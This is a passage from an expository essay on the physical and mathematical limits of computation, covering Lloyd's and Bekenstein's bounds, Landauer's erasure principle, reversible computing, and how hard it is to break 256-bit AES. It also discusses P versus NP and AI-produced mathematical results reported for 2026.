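Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. His limit is *mc*²/*h*, where *h* is 2πħ, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. He relied on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle for energy and time. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the subject, notes that other physicists have largely disputed his treatment, and Lloyd mentions the criticism that he misinterpreted the principle. A more precise measurement of energy need not last longer, although people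 often take the principle to mean that it must. The Margolus–Levitin theorem does not depend on that misreading.

### Memory in a litre and in a black hole

A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Its maximum entropy is the same quantity in different units, *k* ln W, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Its memory in bits is therefore its maximum entropy divided by *k* ln 2.

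To estimate how much memory a kilogram in a litre could hold, Lloyd supposed that all the matter had turned into light. The light would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and an entropy of about 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particle would increase the figure only slightly. Lloyd compares such a memory to a thermonuclear explosion. A kilogram of ordinary matter could store about 10²⁵ bits, one on each atomic nucleus, and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

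If the ultimate laptop uses all its memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross the one-litre machine, so a bit could flip about ten billion times before a signal arrived from the other side. The machine would so be much better at tasks that divide into many separate parts than at tasks in which each step needs the result of the last.

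Compressing the computer shortens the time a signal takes to cross it, until the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its horizon, and for one kilogram it is 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 4.8 million gigabytes. The maximum speed is still 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but a signal can now cross the computer in about the time a bit takes to flip.

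According to Hawking's theory, this computer would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations. Nobody could read the answer unless the escaping radiation carried information about what had fallen in. Work in string theory suggests that it does, but Lloyd leaves the question to a future theory of quantum gravity.

### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a general limit on memory that does not depend on what the memory consists of. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

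2πRE/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits.

Bekenstein argued that if an object with more entropy than this fell into a black hole, total entropy could decrease. That would break the second law of thermodynamics, as extended to include the entropy of black holes.

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the bound for a kilogram inside it is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate for a litre of light. Compressing the kilogram lowers the bound because R shrinks while E stays the same. For the one-kilogram black hole, the bound is exactly the 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits it can store. A related limit, which takes gravity into account, is about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of a region's surface, whatever the region's mass.

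### The whole universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same reasoning to everything we could have received a signal from since the Big Bang. If the universe has age t and density ρ, this region has a volume of roughly (*c*t)³ and an energy of ρ*c*²(*c*t)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

ρ*c*⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations.

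The matter and radiation in the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. Lloyd ignores factors such as 2π, so the figures are rough.

All computers so far could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in total. Lloyd also interprets this figure as the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's whole history. In Lloyd's model, the limit is higher for future computers because it grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times older could have performed a hundred times as many operations.

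| Quantity | Figure | Laws and other premises |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second | Quantum mechanics, E = *mc*², and the premise that every operation leads to a distinguishable state |
| Memory in a litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ bits | Quantum mechanics, thermodynamics, E = *mc*², and the simplification that only light contributes |
| Memory as a black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits | General relativity and the theory of black hole entropy, which nobody has tested directly |
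| Operations in the universe so far | 10¹²⁰ | The premises for speed, the Big Bang model, and the universe's measured age and density |

### Many gates in one distinguishable change

The speed limit applies to computers only if every operation takes them to a distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed quantum computers that do not meet this condition. He started from Feynman's idea of attaching a clock to a computation, which is also the basis of the spectral gap proof. The clock counts the gates that have acted. In Jordan's design, it is in a quantum combination of many neighbouring numbers at once. For a calculation with G gates, the combination spans about G steps and moves along the clock like a wave.

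1. The calculation begins with a long series of idle steps that change nothing. The wave starts entirely within these steps, so none of the real gates has acted yet.
2. The wave passes through the G real gates.
3. It ends in a second series of idle steps, by which point all the gates have acted and someone can read the answer.

When the wave moves forward by one step, it overlaps almost completely with its earlier position, so the new state is very hard to distinguish from the old one. The whole calculation passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, whether it has a thousand gates or a billion, and takes about as long as flipping a few bits. The time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain, but these times are correlated so that the gates still act in the right order. In one of Jordan's examples, four fifths of the steps are idle, and the calculation has at least an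 88 per cent probability of being complete at the end.

The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds for this machine, but it doesn't limit the number of gates. The ratio of clock rate to energy grows in proportion to G, so it has no maximum. If the forces between the computer's parts have a fixed strength, longer calculations need less and less energy but don't run at more gates per second. To get an unlimited clock rate from a fixed amount of energy, Jordan has to let the forces grow without limit too. He leaves open whether another design could avoid this.

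Jordan doubts that our universe allows unlimited speed, but he concludes that a limit on speed needs premises besides energy. A maximum strength for the forces might be enough. A maximum signal speed combined with a maximum density of bits might also be enough, because a gate that acts on two bits takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. It is unknown whether such low-energy computers could correct errors caused by noise.

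For example, suppose that each of the 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram holds one bit and that neighbouring atoms are 0.2 nanometres apart. Light takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to cover this distance. If the atoms work in pairs, they can perform just under 10⁴³ operations per second, about one 70-millionth of Lloyd's figure. Packing the bits more closely would raise this limit. The Bekenstein bound might give the maximum density, but Jordan is not sure that the calculation would be valid, because at such densities it may no longer be clear what it means for a bit to have a location.

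### How much energy faster gates need

Later work returned to the more usual case, where each gate makes a clearly distinguishable change. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) begins with a puck that slides along a track and triggers one gate at each mark. The puck's energy grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the gate rate takes four times the energy.

Woods proved that the same relation limits every computer of a given running time whose control system behaves classically: the gate rate grows at most with the square root of the power. With a "squeezed" quantum control system, in which one quantity is unusually certain at the expense of another, the rate can grow almost in direct proportion to the power. Woods designed a computer of this kind that can run any program, so a general-purpose machine can, at least in theory, approach the relation between energy and speed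 that Lloyd assumed.

Restrepo Gaviria and Woods (2026) have since proved, in *A Square-Root Barrier to Quantum Gate Speed under Linear Coupling*, that squeezing alone is not enough with the usual way of operating gates. Existing quantum computers use pulses of light or microwaves, and the force on each quantum bit is proportional to the strength of the pulse. With such pulses, under some conditions, the gate rate grows at most with the square root of the pulse's energy, whatever quantum state the pulse is in, so gates that are a hundred times faster need ten thousand times the energy. In their simulations, squeezing the pulses changed the rate by less than 1 per cent. To do better, engineers would also have to change how the pulse and the quantum bit interact.

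### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A computer can use energy without turning it into heat, as a swinging pendulum does. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release some heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that only operations that lose information must release heat. NOT loses no information, because its output determines its input. AND does, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

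The minimum heat for erasing one bit follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is *k* ln 2.
2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before. It now has one possible state and no entropy, so its entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2.
3. By the second law, the total entropy of the bit and its surroundings cannot fall. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least *k* ln 2.
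4. When heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T. So Q/T is at least *k* ln 2, which gives Q ≥ *k*T ln 2.

This is Landauer's bound. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin it is a hundred times smaller, but cooling a computer in a warm room does not lower the total energy needed. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, so the room still receives at least *k*T ln 2 of heat, where T is the room's temperature.

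A cylinder containing a single gas molecule shows where the heat comes from. The molecule represents 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. To erase the bit, we slowly push a piston down to the middle, which leaves the molecule in the bottom half wherever it started. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work, on average *k*T ln 2. This energy passes into the surroundings as heat.

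### Measuring the heat

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound for the first time. They used a laser to hold a glass bead, about two thousandths of a millimetre across and floating in liquid, in one of two neighbouring positions, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the positions, applied a force towards the chosen position so that the bead ended up there, and raised the barrier again. As they slowed the erasure to tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards *k*T ln 2. Other groups have since come close to the bound with electrical circuits, tiny magnets and quantum systems.

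A more recent experiment is much faster. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a microscopic strip that vibrates in air about 1,090 times a second. The bit is 0 or 1 depending on which way the strip bends, and electrical forces create the barrier between the two positions. Erasures that take around a fifth of a second reach Landauer's bound to within an uncertainty of 1 per cent. For somewhat shorter erasures, the average work is close to

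*k*T(ln 2 + B/τ),

where τ is the duration and B is about 4.2 vibrations. An erasure that takes 42 vibrations, or 39 thousandths of a second, therefore costs about 0.79 *k*T, compared with the minimum of 0.69 *k*T.

The formula fails for erasures shorter than about two vibrations, because the strip has no time to pass its heat to the air. Erasing the bit then heats the strip, as fast compression heats a gas, and takes at least about *k*T of work, 44 per cent more than the bound. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find efficient ways to erase the bit this quickly. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the network's method needs about a quarter of the work of the simplest method. These experiments confirm that real devices can get very close to the bound, but the reason for thinking that none can beat it is still the second law.

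### Objections to the bound

One objection is that the argument is circular. The objection concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses information about molecules to turn heat into work. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) explains a simple version that Leo Szilard proposed in 1929, in which a cylinder contains a single molecule. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in, inserts a wall, and lets the molecule push the wall back. Each round turns *k*T ln 2 of heat into work, which seems to break the second law. The usual answer is that the demon has to erase its record before the next round, and erasing it takes at least as much work as the demon gained.

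The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in 1999 that physicists cannot defend the second law with a bound they derived from it. Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, conceded in 2003 that the bound is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but argued that it still helps explain why the demon fails. The objection matters less for computers than for the demon, because a limit on computers can rest on the second law as a physical premise, and the evidence for that law is very strong.

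The minimum heat for erasing a bit depends on how much its entropy falls, and is *k*T ln 2 only when the bit is completely random. If we already know that a bit is 0, setting it to 0 takes no action, so the minimum is zero. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has 47 per cent of the entropy of a completely random bit, so the minimum heat for erasing it is 47 per cent as large.

A third objection is that releasing heat is not the same as wasting energy. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that the second law allows the work of an erasure to be recovered. If we compress the one-molecule gas slowly enough, we can recover all the work by letting it expand just as slowly. As it expands, the bit becomes random again and heat flows back in from the surroundings. So an operation can lose information without permanently wasting any energy.

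Conversely, erasing data can require releasing heat even when no information is lost overall. Suppose Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate, each have a copy of the same random bit. If Alice erases her copy, Bob still has his. But she cannot use Bob's copy, so she has to release as much heat as if hers had been the only one. The same thing happens inside a computer when one part erases data that another part could have reconstructed.

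### Computing without erasing

A computer could avoid erasure by keeping a record of every step. Landauer thought this was useless because the record would fill the memory and someone would eventually have to erase it. In 1973 Bennett found a way to get rid of the record without erasing it. The computer does the calculation, copies the answer to a blank part of its memory, then undoes every step in reverse order.

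Each step must be reversible for this to work. One suitable operation is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Suppose we want to know whether three input bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, are all 1. We need two working bits and one bit for the answer, all starting at 0. The table shows what happens when all three inputs are 1.

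| Step | First working bit | Second working bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute *a* AND *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combine the result with *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the result | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undo the second computation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Undo the first computation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the end, the working bits are 0 again whatever the inputs, and the computer has erased nothing. In principle, copying the answer erases nothing either, because the answer goes into a bit known to be 0.

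The calculation takes about twice as long and needs extra memory for the record while it runs. Bennett and others later found better compromises between time and memory, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* describes. Condon and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a method that always keeps both within a fixed multiple of what the original program needs.

Bennett's method also leaves the input in memory. If the computer then overwrites it with the next input, the erasure releases heat. In principle, a computer can remove the input without erasing it by reconstructing it from the answer and using the reconstruction to cancel the stored copy, but only if no two inputs have the same answer. Even then, the reconstruction may take far too long.

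Running a reversible computer at a useful speed also releases heat. Bennett pointed out that random thermal motion could carry such a machine forwards and backwards through its steps without any driving force, but a calculation of a million steps would take about a trillion random moves. A small push forwards makes the machine much faster but releases some heat. In 2022 Hannah Earley calculated how the heat a reversible computer releases depends on its speed and found that slower computers release less.

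Errors also bring back some of the heat that Landauer's principle requires, because correcting an error moves unwanted information from the computer to its surroundings. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) show in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that this heat grows in proportion to the number of steps, even in a reversible machine. If one operation in a million wrongly flips a bit, the minimum heat per operation is only about 0.002 per cent of Landauer's bound. But Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. At that rate it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's power.

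### The heat of whole circuits

In October 2026, Condon and colleagues extended Landauer's argument from single bits to whole circuits. They measured the energy a circuit permanently wastes, which is the heat it releases beyond what the overall loss of information requires. Two circuits that compute the same thing can waste different amounts of energy, depending on how their gates are arranged.

One of their examples is a circuit that checks whether *n* random bits are all 1. The gates can form a tree, which combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. They can also form a chain, which keeps one running result and combines it with each new bit. The waste grows in proportion to *n* in the tree but stays below a fixed amount in the chain, however large *n* is.

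The difference comes from the intermediate results, which the circuit has to erase. In the first layer of the tree, each result has a 1/4 probability of being 1, so it is quite uncertain and takes more energy to erase. In the chain, the running result is almost certainly 0 after the first few bits, so erasing it takes almost no energy. For 1,024 inputs, the entropies of the intermediate results add up to about 500 bits in the tree and about 2 in the chain. But the tree finishes in 10 rounds, while the chain needs 1,023.

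For sorting, Condon and colleagues describe a circuit that loses no energy irreversibly if every order of the inputs is equally likely. They also prove that finding the gates that waste the least energy in a given circuit is NP-hard, although random sampling gives a good approximation. All their designs assume that the gates work extremely slowly and that engineers can build any gate the second law allows, so real circuits may not be able to reach these low figures.

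### How far existing chips are from the bound

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation turns about 10⁻¹⁶ joules into heat in each logical operation, about 35,000 times Landauer's bound at room temperature. Many chips in use in 2026 belong to roughly this generation.

Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) give a much larger ratio in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, writing that modern computers use a billion times more energy than the bound. This would be about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, which is too much for one small transistor but plausible for a complete arithmetic operation, which switches many transistors and moves data around the chip. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 10¹⁶ simple arithmetic operations per second on four-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 10⁻¹³ joules,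 or 35 million times the bound for a single bit.

Most of the heat in existing chips comes from the way they switch, not from Landauer's bound. A conventional chip changes its voltages abruptly and loses the electrical energy each time. If the voltages rise and fall gradually, the chip can recover and reuse part of the energy, but it runs more slowly. More chips can make up for the lost speed when the work divides into many parallel parts, as much AI work does. If the heat per operation is proportional to the speed, twice as many chips at half the speed do the same work with half the heat.

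The London company Vaire Computing has built a test chip called Ice River that combines gradual switching with reversible logic. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a conventional chip for the same computation. Outside engineers called the result exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become common, partly because it is slow. Cutting the 5-nanometre transistor's energy use by 30 per cent would still leave it about 24,000 times above Landauer's bound.

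## Finding a 256-bit secret key

A cipher uses a secret key to scramble a message so that only someone who has the key can read it. One version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that most websites and phones use, uses 256-bit keys. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. The design of AES is public, so an attacker lacks only the key.

No theorem rules out finding the key. An attacker who knows how an encrypted file begins can decrypt the beginning with one key after another until the result matches. AES works on blocks of 128 bits, and three known blocks are almost certain to rule out every key but the right one. The number of keys is finite, so the search must end, and a very lucky attacker could succeed on the first attempt. Any argument that nobody can find the key must therefore rest on the time or energy that finding it would take.

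### Trying every key

Exhaustive search, or trying every key, works well when keys are short. The previous American standard, DES, had 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys per second and found the right one in 56 hours. Testing every key would have taken nine days. The same machine would need about 4 × 10⁵⁸ years to test every 256-bit key.

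The table shows how long faster machines would need if testing a key took one operation. It uses Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer, and his estimate of 10⁴⁰ for a kilogram of ordinary matter.

| Machine | All 256-bit keys | All 512-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer testing 10¹⁸ keys per second | 4 × 10⁵¹ years | 4 × 10¹²⁸ years |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 7 × 10¹⁸ years | 8 × 10⁹⁵ years |
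| Ordinary matter with the mass of the Earth | 60,000 years | 7 × 10⁸¹ years |
| The mass of the Earth at Lloyd's limit | 36 seconds | 10⁷¹ years |

The laws behind Lloyd's limit do not rule out finding a 256-bit key with a computer that has the mass of the Earth. Such a computer could try every key in 36 seconds if each test took one operation. Testing an AES key actually takes tens of thousands of logical operations, but at 40,000 per key the search would still take only about 17 days. The search is impossible today because nobody has the technology to turn a planet into a computer. The physical argument is much stronger for 512-bit keys. There are more than 10¹⁵⁴ of them, and Lloyd estimates that the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

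Energy seems to give a stronger argument for 256 bits too. If the computer erases one bit for each key at 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules for the whole search, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. In the 1990s the cryptographer Bruce Schneier used a similar calculation to argue that such searches would stay infeasible until computers were made of something other than matter.

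But a reversible computer can search without erasing anything. It can use Bennett's method to test a key and undo the test, then add one to the key, which is reversible because subtracting one restores the old key. Correcting errors would still release heat. To keep that heat below the Sun's lifetime output, the computer could make no more than about one error in 10¹⁴ operations, even if it needed only one operation per key. Achieving such a low error rate would be very difficult, but it would not violate the second law.

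### Quantum search

A quantum computer can run the cipher on a combination of all the keys at once, but measuring the result gives one key at random. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way to increase the right key's probability before the measurement.

Each key in the combination has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of measuring that key. For N keys, Grover's algorithm works as follows.

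1. Give every key the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Run the cipher on the combination, and reverse the sign of the amplitude of the key that fits the known text.
3. Calculate the average *m* of all the amplitudes, and replace each amplitude *a* with 2*m* − *a*. The computer does this with a fixed series of gates and never needs to know the amplitudes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times, then measure.

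With four keys, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Step 2 changes the right key's amplitude to −1/2, so the average is 1/4. Step 3 turns the right key's amplitude into 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and each of the others into 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. A single round therefore finds the key with certainty, while trying the keys one by one may take three attempts.

When N is large, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with √N instead of N. A 256-bit key takes about 2.7 × 10³⁸ rounds, a little under 2¹²⁸. A quantum computer that completed a billion rounds per second would need about 8 × 10²¹ years. It would find a 128-bit key in about 460 years, which is one reason cautious users choose 256 bits. Adding machines helps less than in an ordinary search. If a trillion quantum computers divide the keys among themselves, they finish only a million times sooner, because the number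 of rounds each one needs is proportional to the square root of its share.

No algorithm can do much better than Grover's if it can learn about the key only by testing candidates. Bennett and three colleagues proved this before Grover found his algorithm. They compared two runs of the same quantum program, which uses a black box to test keys. In one run the box rejects every key, and in the other it accepts only the key *k*.

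- Each use of the box can move the two quantum states apart by at most twice the size of the amplitude on *k*. The other steps leave the distance between the states unchanged.
- The squares of the N amplitudes add up to at most 1, so their average size is at most 1/√N.
- After T uses of the box, the distance is therefore at most 2T/√N, averaged over all the possible keys *k*.
- To find the key with certainty, the distance has to reach about √2. So T must be at least about 0.7√N.

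Grover's algorithm uses the box about 0.79√N times. The proof is mathematical, but applying it to real machines depends on the physical assumption that they obey quantum mechanics, and on the assumption that the attacker learns nothing from the cipher except whether each key fits.

### Attacks that use the cipher's design

AES is a published sequence of simple operations, so an attacker can look for patterns in them that reveal something about many keys at once. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a method that recovers a 256-bit AES key with work equivalent to about 2²⁵⁴·⁴ trials, a third of what exhaustive search needs. This makes no practical difference, but it shows that trying every key is not the fastest possible attack.

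AES repeats its scrambling operations for ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. Cryptographers test the design by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In July 2026, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds of the 128-bit version, which dated from 2013. The new attack needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ blocks chosen by the attacker, more than any computer could store, so it threatens no real system. The same model's attack on HAWK, a candidate for a digital signature standard, was far more damaging. In a few hours on one server, it worked out secrets from two of HAWK's public test keys, which would let an attacker forge signatures.

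People believe AES is secure because many skilled people have tried to break it for over 25 years and failed. Their failure is evidence that a fast attack is hard to find, but nobody has proved that none exists.

### P versus NP

The most famous conjecture of this kind is that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every question in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether NP contains questions outside P.

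Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes fewer than 45,000 comparisons, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible one.

Finding a key is also an NP problem, because anyone can check a key by using it. We can turn it into yes-or-no questions by asking whether a key that fits the known text starts with 0, then whether its second bit is 0, and so on. After 256 correct answers we have the key.

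A problem is NP-hard if we can quickly reduce every problem in NP to it. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every rule in a list of logical rules hold. To express a cipher in this form, we use one variable for each wire in its circuit. If a gate computes *c* = *a* AND *b*, for example, its rules are "*a* or not *c*", "*b* or not *c*", and "*c* or not *a* or not *b*". A few more rules fix the known text, and any values that satisfy all the rules include the key. A fast general method for satisfiability would therefore find keys. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP, such as satisfiability, is called NP-complete. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

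A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that AES is secure, because nobody has shown that breaking a cipher like AES is NP-hard. P and NP also concern how running times grow as inputs get longer, while AES has a fixed key length. A proof could therefore show that every algorithm eventually becomes slow without ruling out one that is fast at 256 bits.

A proof that P = NP would not necessarily break ciphers either. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but for *n* = 256 it needs 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, far more than exhaustive search. As the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

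P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. He argues that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network. He also argues that nobody has a good approach. But Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson, who now feels "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is near.

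Aaronson expressed his optimism just after two AI proofs of a related conjecture, which concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but the determinant's minus signs make possible shortcuts that avoid most of the work. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut if we use only addition and multiplication. In his notation, the conjecture is VP ≠ VNP.

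On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of his conjecture. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that the number of operations needed for an *n* × *n* table grows at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which is faster than any polynomial. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes the conjecture as a long-standing warm-up for P ≠ NP. But ordinary programs can also compare numbers and manipulate their individual digits, so the theorem does not rule out a fast program for the permanent.

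### A proved limit on running time

Some problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, which adds a time limit to Turing's diagonal argument. One such problem is deciding whether a program, given its own text of *n* symbols as input, prints "yes" within 2ⁿ steps. We can always find out by running the program for that long. Suppose a program Q could answer in only *n*³ steps.

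1. Write a program D that runs Q on D's input and prints the opposite answer. D takes only a little longer than Q.
2. Run D on its own text. If the text is long enough, D finishes well within 2ⁿ steps, and we can lengthen it with instructions that do nothing.
3. If D prints "yes", Q must have answered that D does not print "yes" in time, which is wrong. If D prints "no", Q must have answered that it does, which is also wrong.

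So Q cannot exist, and the same argument excludes every other polynomial. This limit is proven, while P ≠ NP is still a conjecture. It implies that P ≠ EXP, where EXP is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. NP lies between P and EXP, because an algorithm can try every possible piece of evidence in exponential time. So at least one of P ≠ NP and NP ≠ EXP must be true, but the theorem does not determine which.

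The diagonal argument cannot settle P versus NP without some new idea, because it works just as well when every program can consult the same oracle. An argument that works with every oracle would have to give the same answer for all of them, but Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) explains that P equals NP with some oracles and differs from NP with others.

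### A cipher that unlimited computing power cannot break

The one-time pad is a cipher whose security does not depend on a conjecture. It uses a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Each bit of the encrypted text is the same as the message bit if the key bit is 0 and the opposite if the key bit is 1. In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that someone who sees only the encrypted text learns nothing about the message except its length.

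Suppose a spy intercepts the four bits 1011. The message was 0000 if the key was 1011, or 1111 if the key was 0100. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so the intercepted text gives the spy no reason to change any earlier belief about the message. A hypercomputer would not help, because trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys on a 32-letter message, at eight bits per letter, would produce every possible 32-letter text with no sign of which was sent.

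Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Every message must remain possible after an attacker sees the encrypted text, and each key decrypts that text to only one message. A 256-bit key can therefore give perfect secrecy to at most 256 bits of data. AES uses one key for gigabytes of data, so an attacker with unlimited time could find the key.

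Shannon's theorem holds in every possible world, but a real pad also needs a source of randomness, a secure way to deliver the key, and people who follow the rules. In the 1940s, Soviet agencies used some pads twice. Combining two texts encrypted with the same pad cancels the key and leaves a combination of the two messages. American and British codebreakers used this to read parts of the Soviet messages.

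### Conjectures that AI settled in 2026

Limits that depend on conjectures can become firmer or disappear when mathematicians learn more, and both happened in the autumn of 2026.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one value forces the values connected to it. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard if we allow a few rules to be broken. For instance, if the variables can take enough different values, it would be NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied together from those where at most 1 per cent can.

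OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version checked by the program Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof centres on a new code, which she called "some alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An approximation method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. Earlier work showed that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard if Khot's conjecture is true. The claim that no fast method can do better used to depend on both Khot's conjecture and P ≠ NP, and now depends only on P ≠ NP.

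Later the same month, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that many other limits had relied on. It held that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems with three variables per rule must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, though not slowly enough to show that P = NP. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the algorithm improves on exhaustive search only when the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits. The rules that describe AES would fit on a phone, and on an input that small the algorithm tries every possibility. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will beat the satisfiability programs that engineers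 already use.

### Lattices and the exchange of keys

An attacker may be able to learn a 256-bit key without searching for it. Two computers on the internet usually use public-key cryptography to agree on a key over an open connection, and anyone who breaks that step learns the key. The most widely used public-key systems rely on the difficulty of problems such as factoring large numbers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve these problems in polynomial time.

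NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved replacements based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One basic problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position. This is easy on a sheet of paper, but no one knows a fast method in hundreds of dimensions when the grid is described awkwardly. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use module lattices, whose repeating structure makes the keys shorter.

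On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when *n* = 1,024, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

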